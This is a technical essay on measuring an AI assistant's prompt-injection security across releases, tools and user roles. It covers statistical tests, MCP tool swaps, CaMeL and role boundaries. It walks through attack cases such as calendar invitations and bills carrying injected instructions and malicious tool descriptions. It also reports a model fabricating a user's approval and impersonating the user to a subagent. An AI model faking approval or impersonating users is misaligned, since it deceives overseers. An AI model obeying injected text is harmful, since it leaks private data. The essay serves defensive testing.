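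Salako and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain point, more clean running of the old system reduces the worst-case confidence in the new one. An assessor who states only beliefs like C and f has not ruled out that the old system is extremely good and its replacement just misses the target, and each clean run of the old system makes that more likely. They expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable, and take the result as a reason to look for evidence against it.

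### Attackers who learn

The reliability models assume that the demands on a system keep arriving in the same proportions. An attacker who learns the system's weaknesses changes those proportions, which a reactor does not do to its shutdown software, so the failure rate can rise while the software stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise argues that a measured harm rate applies only to the specific combination of model, attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol. The two versions of Shade showed how much the attack procedure alone can matter.

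Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe one system that moves to a new environment the assessor believes is no more demanding than the old one. Engineers held that belief when they reused part of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance equipment in Ariane 5, and they were wrong. For the company, let *g* be the probability that September's attackers are no more effective than the testers were in March. After one release, the company's confidence is at least C + f + g − 2. This minimum is 35% if *g* is 0.5 and zero if *g* is near zero, however good the new model is.

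The company can raise g by giving its testers advantages that real attackers lack, such as the system prompt and hundreds of attempts. Salako and colleagues accept such stress testing as evidence about less demanding conditions. But the advantage shrinks as attackers improve, and nobody has a good way to estimate how fast. The reliability results therefore hold only if attackers' methods stay the same. The company can carry forward a claim about attackers who use the methods from March, but it has to test against new methods even if it hasn't changed the assistant.

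### Replaying the same attacks

The company can also look for a decline directly. If September's version also resists 1,000 attempts, security could still have declined, but the result is weak evidence against a doubling of the attack success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A run of 1,000 clean attempts is about 37% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so by Kaur's method it reduces the odds of the higher rate to about 37% of what they were.

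A comparison is more sensitive when testers run the same attacks on both versions and compare the results attack by attack. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947). Testers set aside attacks that work on both versions or on neither, because these don't show which version is worse. If the versions are equally resistant, each remaining attack is as likely to have worked only on the old version as only on the new one.

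Suppose testers replay 1,000 attacks, of which 12 work on both versions, five only on the old one and 15 only on the new one. If the two versions were equally secure, the chance that at least 15 of the 20 attacks that work on only one version would work on the new one is 2.1%. This is below the usual 5% level, so it counts as evidence of a decline. If the testers had compared only the totals, 17 and 27, as if they came from unrelated sets of attacks, the figure would have been 6.4% and they would have missed the decline.

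If no attack works on the old version, five that work on the new one are enough evidence that it is worse, since a fair coin has a 3.1% chance of landing heads five times in a row. The company should still act on a single confirmed payroll leak, because that is a flaw regardless of the statistical result. The statistical test only helps the company judge whether the new version is worse or the old one might also have leaked the payroll on another try.

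Some test results change even when the model and the questions stay the same. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice on 25,282 questions with randomness set to zero, and 1.31% of the answers switched between right and wrong because of small rounding errors in the computation. Using different hardware or serving software switched up to 2.8% of the answers. They also tested two compressed versions of the model, which changed similar shares of the answers, 8.7% and 9.0%. One had no detectable loss of accuracy, while the other was clearly worse, by 0.79 percentage points. Testers therefore need to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

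Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing items whose outcome never varies in repeated runs. In one set of 12,032 questions, this removed almost half the items, and the rest still captured 86% of the changes that later appeared in a compressed model. The advice is risky for security tests because almost every attack on a resistant system fails every time. Testers who followed the advice would discard most of their set, including attacks that a new release might let through.

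A decline in one scenario can also be hidden in the total for all 50. To detect this, Kübler and colleagues test the scenario with the largest standardised drop, using simulation to correct for having picked the worst one. Their pooled test is more sensitive when the decline is spread across tasks. Both tests assume the attacks are independent, so 15 rewordings of one trick should not count as 15 separate results.

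Another weakness of replay is that it uses attacks written for older models. A comparison is fairer if testers give the same adaptive attacker the same number of attempts against each version and pair the results by scenario. If they upgrade the attack tool between runs, they can't tell whether the assistant got worse or the attacker got better.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose that the true success rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, and the company wants an 80% chance of noticing. It tests each version with a separate set of independent attempts and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of attempts for each version is

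n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,824

On a standard bell curve, 5% of values lie above 1.645 and 20% lie above 0.842, so these numbers correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a decline. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single attempt on each version, and the last term is the square of the difference the company wants to detect. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 18,500 attempts per version, because this difference is ten times smaller and halving a small difference roughly doubles or quadruples the number of attempts needed. Attempts that share a scenario provide less information, which raises the number further.

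*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so a total of about 3,650 attempts across the two versions would cost roughly $18,000 to $55,000.

Pairing can reduce the number of attacks needed. By the formula of Kübler and colleagues, that number is (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / (0.02 − 0.01)², where *d* is the share of attacks with different outcomes on the two versions. If outcomes on the two versions are unrelated, *d* is about 3% and the company again needs about 1,800 attacks. If every attack that works on the old version also works on the new one, *d* is only 1% and the company needs about 620, or about 670 by an exact calculation. The company won't know *d* in advance, but it can estimate it from a small trial.

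### Showing that a release is no worse

A test may show no significant decline in security because it was too small to detect one. If one of 100 attacks succeeds against each version, the measured difference is zero, but the new version's true attack success rate could still be 2.3 percentage points higher than the old version's.

In a non-inferiority test, the company starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin, and requires evidence against it. Suppose that the margin is one percentage point, and that ten of 1,000 attacks succeed against the old version and 12 of a separate 1,000 against the new one. The measured difference is 0.2 points, and its upper 95% limit is

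0.2 + 1.645 × 0.47 = 0.97 points

where 0.47 is the standard error of the difference. The release passes, but only just. If both true rates are 1%, the company needs about 1,220 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of passing.

Bhardwaj similarly defines a regression as a fall in an agent's pass rate of more than a stated amount, and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests too small to show whether a regression occurred. Without that verdict, a team under pressure may treat a lack of evidence as a pass.

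The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results, and it should keep comparing new releases with the same reference version. If each release may be one point worse than the one before it, the system can become five points worse over five releases without failing a test.

Passing a non-inferiority test also provides evidence for f, but only for the weaker claim that the new version's rate exceeds the old one's by less than the margin. If the company treats the test's 95% confidence as f, it can combine it with March's 95% and be at least 90% confident that the new rate is below 1.3%, the old limit plus the margin. It could reach the same limit at the same confidence with 176 clean attempts on the new version alone. For a system that attackers almost never beat, a fresh test is usually a better use of money than showing that the new version is close to the old one.

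### Looking more than once

If a company tests 20 releases at the 5% level and none is worse, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm. Testing each release at the 0.25% level restores an overall risk of about 5%, but the company then needs about 3,900 attempts per version instead of 1,800 to detect the same doubling. The problem is much larger in automatic monitoring. At the 5% level, the hourly checks on 189 endpoints would have produced about nine false alarms an hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* set its threshold at 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

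The risk also grows within a single test if testers check the result after every batch and stop as soon as it looks significant. Sequential methods correct for these repeated checks. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, updates a ratio after every attempt to show how likely the results are under one success rate compared with another. To distinguish 1% from 2%, the tester starts with a ratio of 1. Each successful attack multiplies it by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each failed one by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a missed decline, the tester raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and passes the release when it falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

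The tester can work out the stopping points in advance:

| Successful attacks so far | Pass if the test reaches attempt | Alarm if this count comes by attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | no alarm possible |
| 1 | 223 | no alarm possible |
| 2 | 293 | no alarm possible |
| 3 | 362 | no alarm possible |
| 4 | 431 | 4 |
| 5 | 500 | 73 |
| 6 | 570 | 142 |

On average, the test takes about 430 attempts if the true rate is 1% and 490 if it is 2%, compared with about 790 for a fixed-length test with the same risks. These figures are lower than 1,800 mainly because the tester compares the new version with a fixed rate of 1% and doesn't also have to measure the old version. Bhardwaj reports that Wald's method reduced the number of runs by 78% in three agent scenarios, though these measured the quality of the agents' work, not their security.

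Wald's test controls the risk of a false alarm within one release, but that risk still grows over 20 separate tests. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that can continue indefinitely. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, with each new result, bets that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the stake after every result and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. A tolerance setting makes the bets less favourable, so that small changes don't trigger an alarm.

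Richter and colleagues tried this on three open models, using further training to remove the models' safety training and scoring the answers for toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models.

The company could apply a simple version to its paired attacks. The tester multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time an attack works only on the new version, and by 0.5 each time one works only on the old version. Eight attacks in a row that work only on the new version bring the stake to 25.6 and raise the alarm. The earlier result of 15 against five would end at only 13.7, although McNemar's test found it significant. The company loses some sensitivity but can check the results at any time.

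The company can carry the stake from one release to the next and keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, if it draws new attacks each time and can still run the March version for comparison. But good releases shrink the stake. After ten results for the new version and ten against it, the stake is down to 0.06, and raising an alarm would then take 15 results in a row against the new version instead of eight. The company can notice a decline sooner by resetting the stake to 1 for every release, but then each release carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

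## New tools, new safeguards and controls outside the model

In June the company connects its assistant to the staff calendar. The model, the system prompt and the files stay the same. The assistant can now read a user's appointments, create events and invite guests. The calendar emails every guest the event's title and description.

### What a calendar adds for an attacker

Anyone who knows an employee's address can send an invitation, so the calendar is a new place to plant instructions. It also gives attackers new actions to trigger, such as cancelling a meeting, which can do harm even if no data leaves the company. Private data could also leak in a new way, because the assistant could copy salary figures into an event's description and invite an outside guest.

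To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs a place to plant text, a store of private data and a channel for sending the data out. In March, an attacker could plant text in the HR or finance files, both of which also held private data, and email was the only channel, which made 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 routes. The calendar adds one of each, since appointments can be confidential too, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 routes, of which the March test covered at most four.

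*MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes attacks of this kind, in which each tool is legitimate but the combination is dangerous. A reviewer who approved the file search, email and calendar tools one at a time could miss all 14 new routes.

A new tool can also affect how the assistant uses the old ones, because the model reads every tool's description. *MCPGuard* (2025) explains that a malicious description can include a "global rule", such as a requirement that every other tool call go through this tool first. A malicious tool can also take the name of a legitimate one, so the software calls the wrong program. Even an honest description changes what the model reads, so the assistant may respond differently to attacks that failed in March.

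| What the company had in March | After it adds the calendar |
|---|---|
| 1,000 failed attempts to get data out by email | Weaker evidence, because the model has new text to read and new actions to choose from |
| The conclusion that no data left the company | Lapses, because the judge checked only outgoing email |
| The assumption that attackers must get text into a company file | Lapses, because an invitation is enough |
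| Search code that refuses files the user may not open | Still holds for the file search, but does not cover the calendar |
| The 50 scenarios and the email judge | Reusable, with additions for the calendar |

The company should replay the old attempts, but new scenarios matter more. A good first one is an invitation containing instructions for the assistant to put payroll data into an event with an outside guest, since this attack uses the calendar both to deliver the malicious instructions and to leak the data.

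### Approved tools that change later

Someone other than the company may run the calendar link. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in late 2024. A program called an MCP server gives the model a description of each tool and runs the tool when the model calls it.

Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a provider makes an approved tool malicious. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". The provider later makes it search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload the files it finds, but keeps the name and version number so that the user's software does not ask for approval again. Standard MCP software typically does not recheck a tool's full definition at each call. According to *MCPThreatHive*, the protocol also has no way to tie a tool description to a fixed version.

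The provider can change an approved tool in several ways. *MCP-38* (2026) lists a swapped description, a redirect to another server, altered code behind the same interface, a malicious update to a software library the tool relies on, and a series of changes too small to raise an alarm. The company can catch a swapped description by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and refusing the tool if the hash changes. It should compare each new description with the one it approved, not with the previous version. But a hash of the description does not detect altered code on the provider's server.

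To catch altered code, the company has to check what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending a tool the same fixed questions twice at approval to measure how much its answers normally vary. If later answers differ by more than that, the tool has drifted. The researchers followed tools on 16 servers for at least 77 days. The same seven tools had drifted at each of the ten checks from day 22 onwards, although every server still reported its original version number.

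Drift is not necessarily a sign of an attack. One tool reported current conditions, so its answer was supposed to change. The researchers left three more tools out of the count because they seemed to drift only as a result of the researchers' equipment and software.

In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, the method reduced the share of corrupted tool calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But it refused only three of seven changes on the side of the registry, the catalogue that lists the tools. For three of the four changes it accepted, the researchers had recorded only one question. This made the permitted difference larger than any difference that could occur, so the check could not have refused them.

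A hostile provider might also recognise the test questions and answer them as before. The company is safer if it runs its own copy of the tool at a fixed version and treats every update as a new integration. If only the provider can run the tool, the company can at least limit the data it sends to the provider.

### A safeguard that handed requests to an older model

Adding a safeguard can also have side effects. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the fallbacks to Claude Opus 4.8 came from a cyber classifier meant to stop people from using the model for hacking. The classifier is unrelated to prompt injection, but it determines which model processes the attacker's text.

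In the coding test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the "Fable 5.1" requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it answered. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rate for "Fable 5.1", 9.26%, is therefore almost entirely a result for Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 handed 57% of its requests to another model and had an attack success rate of 2.68%, while Claude Sonnet 5 handed off none and had a rate of 0.3%.

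No attack succeeded in 369 requests. If the requests are independent, the formula for zero successes gives an upper limit of 0.8% on the attack success rate. The newer Shade test provides stronger evidence. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in that test, and attacks succeeded only on those. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself with no successful attacks, which lowers the limit to 0.1%.

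These figures still make the comparison between the two models look more certain than it is, because the models received different requests. The classifier forwarded the requests that looked like hacking, and those may be easier to attack. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against earlier Claude models, possibly including Opus 4.8. To separate these effects, testers would have to send the same attacks to both models.

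The same pattern appeared in the browser test without safeguards against injection. There, requests that looked like hacking went to Opus 4.8 and those that touched on dangerous biology went to Opus 5. Anthropic gives the share of fallbacks and the number of successes, from which the approximate rates follow:

| Model answering | Share of 1,100 attempts | Successful attacks | Approximate success rate |
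|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 8 | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, after a fallback | 11% | 20 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5, after a fallback | 5% | 1 | 2% |

The only attack that got past auto mode in this test, against Claude Fable 5, also succeeded after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

On Gray Swan's benchmark of competition attacks, however, fallback made no measurable difference to how often attacks succeeded. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that the older model answered (0.06%), and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered (0.07%). Five successes are too few to rule out a large difference, since the true rate after a fallback could be as high as 0.29%. The figures for Fable 5 are better evidence, because 60% of its runs fell back. Attacks succeeded in 1.13% of those runs and in 1.43% of the rest.

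The tests may disagree because they used different kinds of attacker. The competition attacks were fixed, whereas Shade had practised on older Claude models in the same scenarios. The older model may also look more resistant to attack than it is, because the benchmark's fallbacks occurred mostly in coding scenarios. In the Fable 5.1 test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in only 0.3% of coding cases, compared with 4.1% of computer-use cases.

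The cyber classifier thus reduces one risk but can increase another. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in its audit of general behaviour, where falling back to older models made several scores slightly worse because those models are less well aligned. The fallback may still be worthwhile, because the older models are also less capable of helping a hacker. However, an attacker might exploit the fallback by adding hacking terms to a document so that the weaker model handles the request.

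Anyone who adjusts such a classifier should therefore repeat the prompt injection tests. Anthropic made Fable 5.1's safeguards less prone to false alarms than Fable 5's were at launch, and the share of fallbacks on Gray Swan's benchmark was 23%, compared with 60% for Fable 5. Testers should also record which model answered each request and calculate a separate success rate for each model. Otherwise they may attribute an old model's failures to a new one, or the reverse.

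### Product results and bare models

Developers often sell the same model both as a finished product and through an API, an interface that lets customers build their own software around the model. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, the attack success rate was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% rate applies to Anthropic's own products and that the API doesn't include those safeguards. It advises buyers to get written confirmation of which rate applies to them.

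A company that builds its own browser agent on the API cannot use the 0.5% figure. It cannot simply use the higher figure either, because its agent has a different system prompt and different tools. Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1 inside its product Claude Cowork and published rates of 0% with auto mode and 2.64% with no safeguards against injection. Cowork users can never have the second configuration, because the product always inspects tool results for injected instructions. Using Cowork with auto mode off falls somewhere between the two configurations, and neither rate applies to it.

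Comparisons between developers have the same problem. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public endpoints, which may include extra safeguards.

A separate safeguard's test results depend on the model it protects, which matters to a company that buys one and relies on those results. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with five models. One of them, PIGuard, is a filter that scores each sentence in a tool's output and deletes those that look like injected instructions. It stopped every attack from a fixed list on all five models. Ma and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, given only how often each version had worked. The rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time when the filter protected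 GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One of the successful attacks was a bill with a notice that the payment destination had changed, followed by the attacker's account number. No sentence read like a command to an AI system, so PIGuard passed the bill on unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

### 720 configurations and 30 tests

Suppose the company offers its assistant with four model settings, six sets of tools, three user roles, five document sources, and safeguards on or off. That makes 4 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 720 configurations. Repeating the 1,000 attempts from March in each would take 720,000 attempts. Bhardwaj estimates that each run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15, so the full set would cost at least $3.6 million.

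Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage. Each test uses one value of every factor, and any two values of different factors must appear together in at least one test. The calendar, for example, has to appear with every role and every document source. The company needs at least 30 tests because there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of a tool set and a document source, and each test covers only one of them. Thirty tests are also enough here. There are 155 pairs in all, each test covers ten, and a careful arrangement can fit the remaining pairs into the same 30 tests.

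Tests that cover every pair of settings can miss failures that need three conditions. Suppose the assistant leaks the payroll only when it has the calendar, searches the HR files and is working for a manager. In a pairwise set of 30 tests, the calendar and the HR files appear together exactly once, with one of the three roles. If the testers assigned roles at random, the user in that test has a two-in-three chance of not being a manager. The 720 configurations contain 580 different combinations of three settings, and 30 tests can cover at most 300 of them. Covering all 580 would take at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 tests.

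The high success rate in the fallback case appeared under three conditions of this kind: the model had the cyber classifier, it was working on coding tasks, and it faced an attacker like Shade. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in the same tasks, only 10% of Fable 5.1's requests fell back in the computer-use test, and the competition attacks showed no difference.

The tests can also cover a pair without testing it well. If the company makes 20 attempts in each of the 30 tests, a clean result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 13.9% in any one of them. Making 1,000 attempts in each would bring the total to 30,000 and cost at least $150,000. The method also covers only the factors on the list. If nobody listed the version of a third-party tool, all 30 tests could pass just before the provider changes it.

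The company probably doesn't use all 720 configurations. It can count the ones its staff use, thoroughly test those with the most private data and the most ways to send data out, and use pairwise tests to look for unexpected problems in the rest. It can also switch off configurations that nobody needs.

### Rules that a new model cannot break

The company would need fewer repeat tests if some of its protection did not depend on how the model responds. A mail server that blocks all the assistant's messages to outside addresses will still block them after a model upgrade, even if the new model tries to send emails that the old one never would have.

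Evidence about rules in ordinary code therefore holds up better after a model change than any count of failed attacks, but it may not hold after the company adds a new tool. For example, the mail server's rule does not apply to the calendar, which sends its own emails to guests. The company can block every tool by default until someone has written a rule for it, so that a forgotten rule makes the assistant less useful instead of causing a leak.

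Natanzi and Tang treat such deterministic controls as a separate layer of defence, alongside model training and monitoring. The simplest are permissions, which limit the files and actions available to the assistant, and isolation, which runs it in a closed environment, for example one without internet access. Both can be too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an isolated assistant is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can still make it send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

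A data-flow rule is more precise. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether it may go to a particular destination. The assistant could then email a meeting summary to a client but not a salary from an HR file.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent's work between two models and an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program line by line:

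1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program for the task. It never sees the content of files or emails.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores what the tools return in variables.
3. If the program needs someone to read that content, for example to summarise it, a "quarantined" model does so. This model cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against the security policies before every tool call.

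Suppose a manager asks the assistant to summarise a CV and send the summary to a colleague, Julie. The program reads the CV, gets a summary from the quarantined model and sends one email to Julie. If the CV contains an instruction to email the payroll to a stranger, the quarantined model may obey it and write a strange summary, but the CV cannot add a second email to the program.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan written from trusted information. The guarantee comes from the interpreter, so it still holds when the company replaces either model. The company would have to check that the new model writes programs that do the job.

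The guarantee assumes that tool descriptions can be trusted. A provider who rewrites a description after approval can therefore give instructions directly to the privileged model, so the company still has to check its tools for changes.

CaMeL also does not guarantee that the agent's answers are true. An attacker can still corrupt a summary or, if the program takes an email address from a file, change who receives the email. CaMeL's security policies are meant to stop the email from going to the wrong person, but somebody has to write them for each set of tools.

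### What CaMeL costs

Ma and colleagues tested agents using 57 tasks in banking, Slack and travel and 389 pairings of a task with an attacker's goal. They measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed and how often their rewritten attacks succeeded. They used the policies that CaMeL's creators had written.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
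|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

For GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped attacks that had succeeded about half the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced successful attacks from seven to two, but the user lost 17 of 40 completed tasks. That loss outweighs the benefit if these attacks are the main concern. CaMeL makes more sense for a company that expects much stronger attackers or cannot tolerate even a rare leak. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were in the travel tasks, probably because an attacker can reach some goals in those tasks by changing a recommendation, without any extra tool call.

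CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models get better at writing programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that an agent shares with four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, these tests ran without security policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the policies on halves the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

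Most of the failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues occurred because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, so it cannot add a step when a file turns out to require one. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" is nearly impossible, because the list determines the actions. Such requests are also the most dangerous for an ordinary agent, so part of CaMeL's security comes from not carrying them out. Without a defence, the rewritten attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 79% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside content, and in 32% where the user specified everything.

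In an extreme case, other researchers found that agents with CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, and that no attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive new policies.

### Gaps in the guarantee

An attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If a program sends one message when an invoice is overdue and another when it is not, an attacker can control which message goes out by putting a false date in the invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and control-flow integrity permits it because both messages were in the plan.

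Garby and colleagues also found a gap in how CaMeL tracks private data. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as private only if the program makes that change. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so "rich" stays true and unmarked. If a later line emails an outsider when "rich" is true, the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high.

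A second gap is in the loop that restarts a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one yes-or-no fact about private data. One such fact may be harmless, but with unlimited retries an attacker could work out the whole secret.

Neither gap gives an outsider an easy attack, because someone who plants text in a file cannot write the privileged model's program. That program might still contain such a pattern by accident. The gaps also show that CaMeL's protection is not yet proven, and its creators call formal verification a crucial direction for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make it hard to determine in advance where data can flow.

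Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved that its interpreter tracks these flows correctly. They wrote the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The proof covers every program in the new language, including those a model writes. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof covers how information flows, so an attack may still count as successful under a benchmark's definition without breaking that property.

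Connecting two protected agents can create another security gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no security policies. One coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

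The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, and its agents can freely pass results to one another, some user request will break the guarantee. To prevent this, they send instructions and data separately. The coordinator sends the instruction "send the provided content to the recipient", and the interpreter delivers the content as a variable that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read.

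They tested the remedy on 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and never when instructions and data were separate. The attacks came from a benchmark and had no effect on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the last result is weak evidence that the remedy would stop stronger attackers. The interpreter's rule is better evidence because it blocks any request whose instructions contain data from a tool.

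If the company's calendar link is an agent with its own model, protecting the assistant and the calendar separately is not enough. Before connecting them, an engineer should check that text from an invitation cannot reach either agent as an instruction.

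## User roles and source documents

The company's assistant serves employees, managers and contractors. If the testers had made all 1,000 attempts in March from an employee's account, they would have no results for managers or contractors. If they had instead divided the 50 scenarios equally among the three roles, about 17 would have tested managers. With each scenario counted as one observation, the upper limit on the share of vulnerable scenarios would be 16% for managers, compared with 5.8% for all 50 scenarios together.

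### Why results differ between roles

A hijacked assistant can usually do whatever its current user can. The same injected text can therefore be a nuisance in a contractor's session and a serious breach in a manager's, where the assistant may be able to approve invoices.

An attack can also fail because of permissions that differ between roles. If employees aren't allowed to open CVs, an assistant working for an employee never reads the hidden instructions in the applicant's CV, and all 20 attempts in that scenario fail. The testers would learn nothing about how the model responds to those instructions. The model would first read them when a manager asked for a summary of the CV.

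The likely attacker also differs by user role. For managers, the main danger is an outsider who plants text, whereas a contractor may be the attacker and may simply ask for files that are off limits.

A contractor who asks the assistant for the payroll is most likely to get it if the assistant searches with its own account, which can read everything, rather than with the contractor's access rights. Security engineers call a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them a confused deputy, and Natanzi and Tang list this problem among the typical weaknesses of agents with tools. Testers who log in as managers can't find the fault, because managers are allowed to see the payroll.

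### Enforced and claimed roles

The system enforces a role if its software reads the role from the user's login and removes documents forbidden to that role before the model sees them. If a contractor types "I'm covering for the payroll manager today" and the software leaves it to the model to accept or reject this, the role is only claimed.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5 and about as readily as Mythos 5. In the automated audit, one model acted out about 2,100 scenarios with each model under test, over some 4,100 sessions, and another model scored the behaviour. The score rises when a model treats an unverifiable claim of permission as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline. Anthropic considers such scores useful mainly for comparing models, so a company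 can't use them to calculate how often a contractor's lie would work.

A company that moves from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 might weaken any role boundary that depends on the model's judgement, even though Fable 5.1 scores better on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

The false claim can also come from the model. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the software required the user's explicit approval for a deletion and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user gave it. In another case, a subagent (a second copy of the model working on part of the task) refused to post a review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new subagent and told it "I am [the user's name]". A safeguard blocked the post. Anthropic saw such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, but an approval that the model can write is poor evidence that the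 user agreed. The software should take approvals from a button or a login that the model cannot operate.

Testers can check whether a false claim of authority affects access by sending the same request for a forbidden document from a contractor's account, with and without the claim. If the system enforces roles, no forbidden document should appear in the search log in either case. If the claim changes what the contractor gets, the model is controlling access that the software should control.

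### Answers that should not change

The boundary between roles can be expressed as a rule that testers can check. If someone changes only documents that a role may not read, the distribution of answers to that role should stay the same. The rule refers to a distribution because the model's answers vary from run to run. In symbols,

P(answer | question, role, R, U) = P(answer | question, role, R, U′)

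where R is the set of documents the role may read, and U and U′ are two versions of all the others. Computer scientists call this property noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined for ordinary computer systems in 1982.

To use the rule, the company first needs a table of who may read what. It then adds marker documents, which contain invented facts that nobody could guess or find elsewhere. The testers build two copies of the index, the searchable store of the company's documents, with different markers in each:

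| Document | Contractor | Employee | Manager | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Visitors park in bay 17 | Visitors park in bay 17 |
| Team holiday plan | No | Yes | Yes | Picnic at Harrow Lake | Picnic at Fenwick Hill |
| Salary of an invented employee | No | No | Yes | $61,430 | $48,270 |
| Memo on the Leeds office | No | No | Yes | Will close in May | Will stay open |

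For a contractor, the two copies differ only in documents the contractor may not read. To test an employee's access, the testers put the same holiday plan in both copies. They then ask both copies the same questions from the same account, repeating each question many times, and compare the answers and tool calls.

Testers should begin with a manager, who should get $61,430 from copy A and $48,270 from copy B. If the manager gets neither figure, the search isn't finding the record, and a clean result for the contractor doesn't show that the contractor is blocked from seeing it.

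A single answer to a contractor that contains $61,430 is enough to show that the assistant has leaked the record. If neither salary appears in 300 independent answers, the upper limit on the leak rate for those questions is about 1%.

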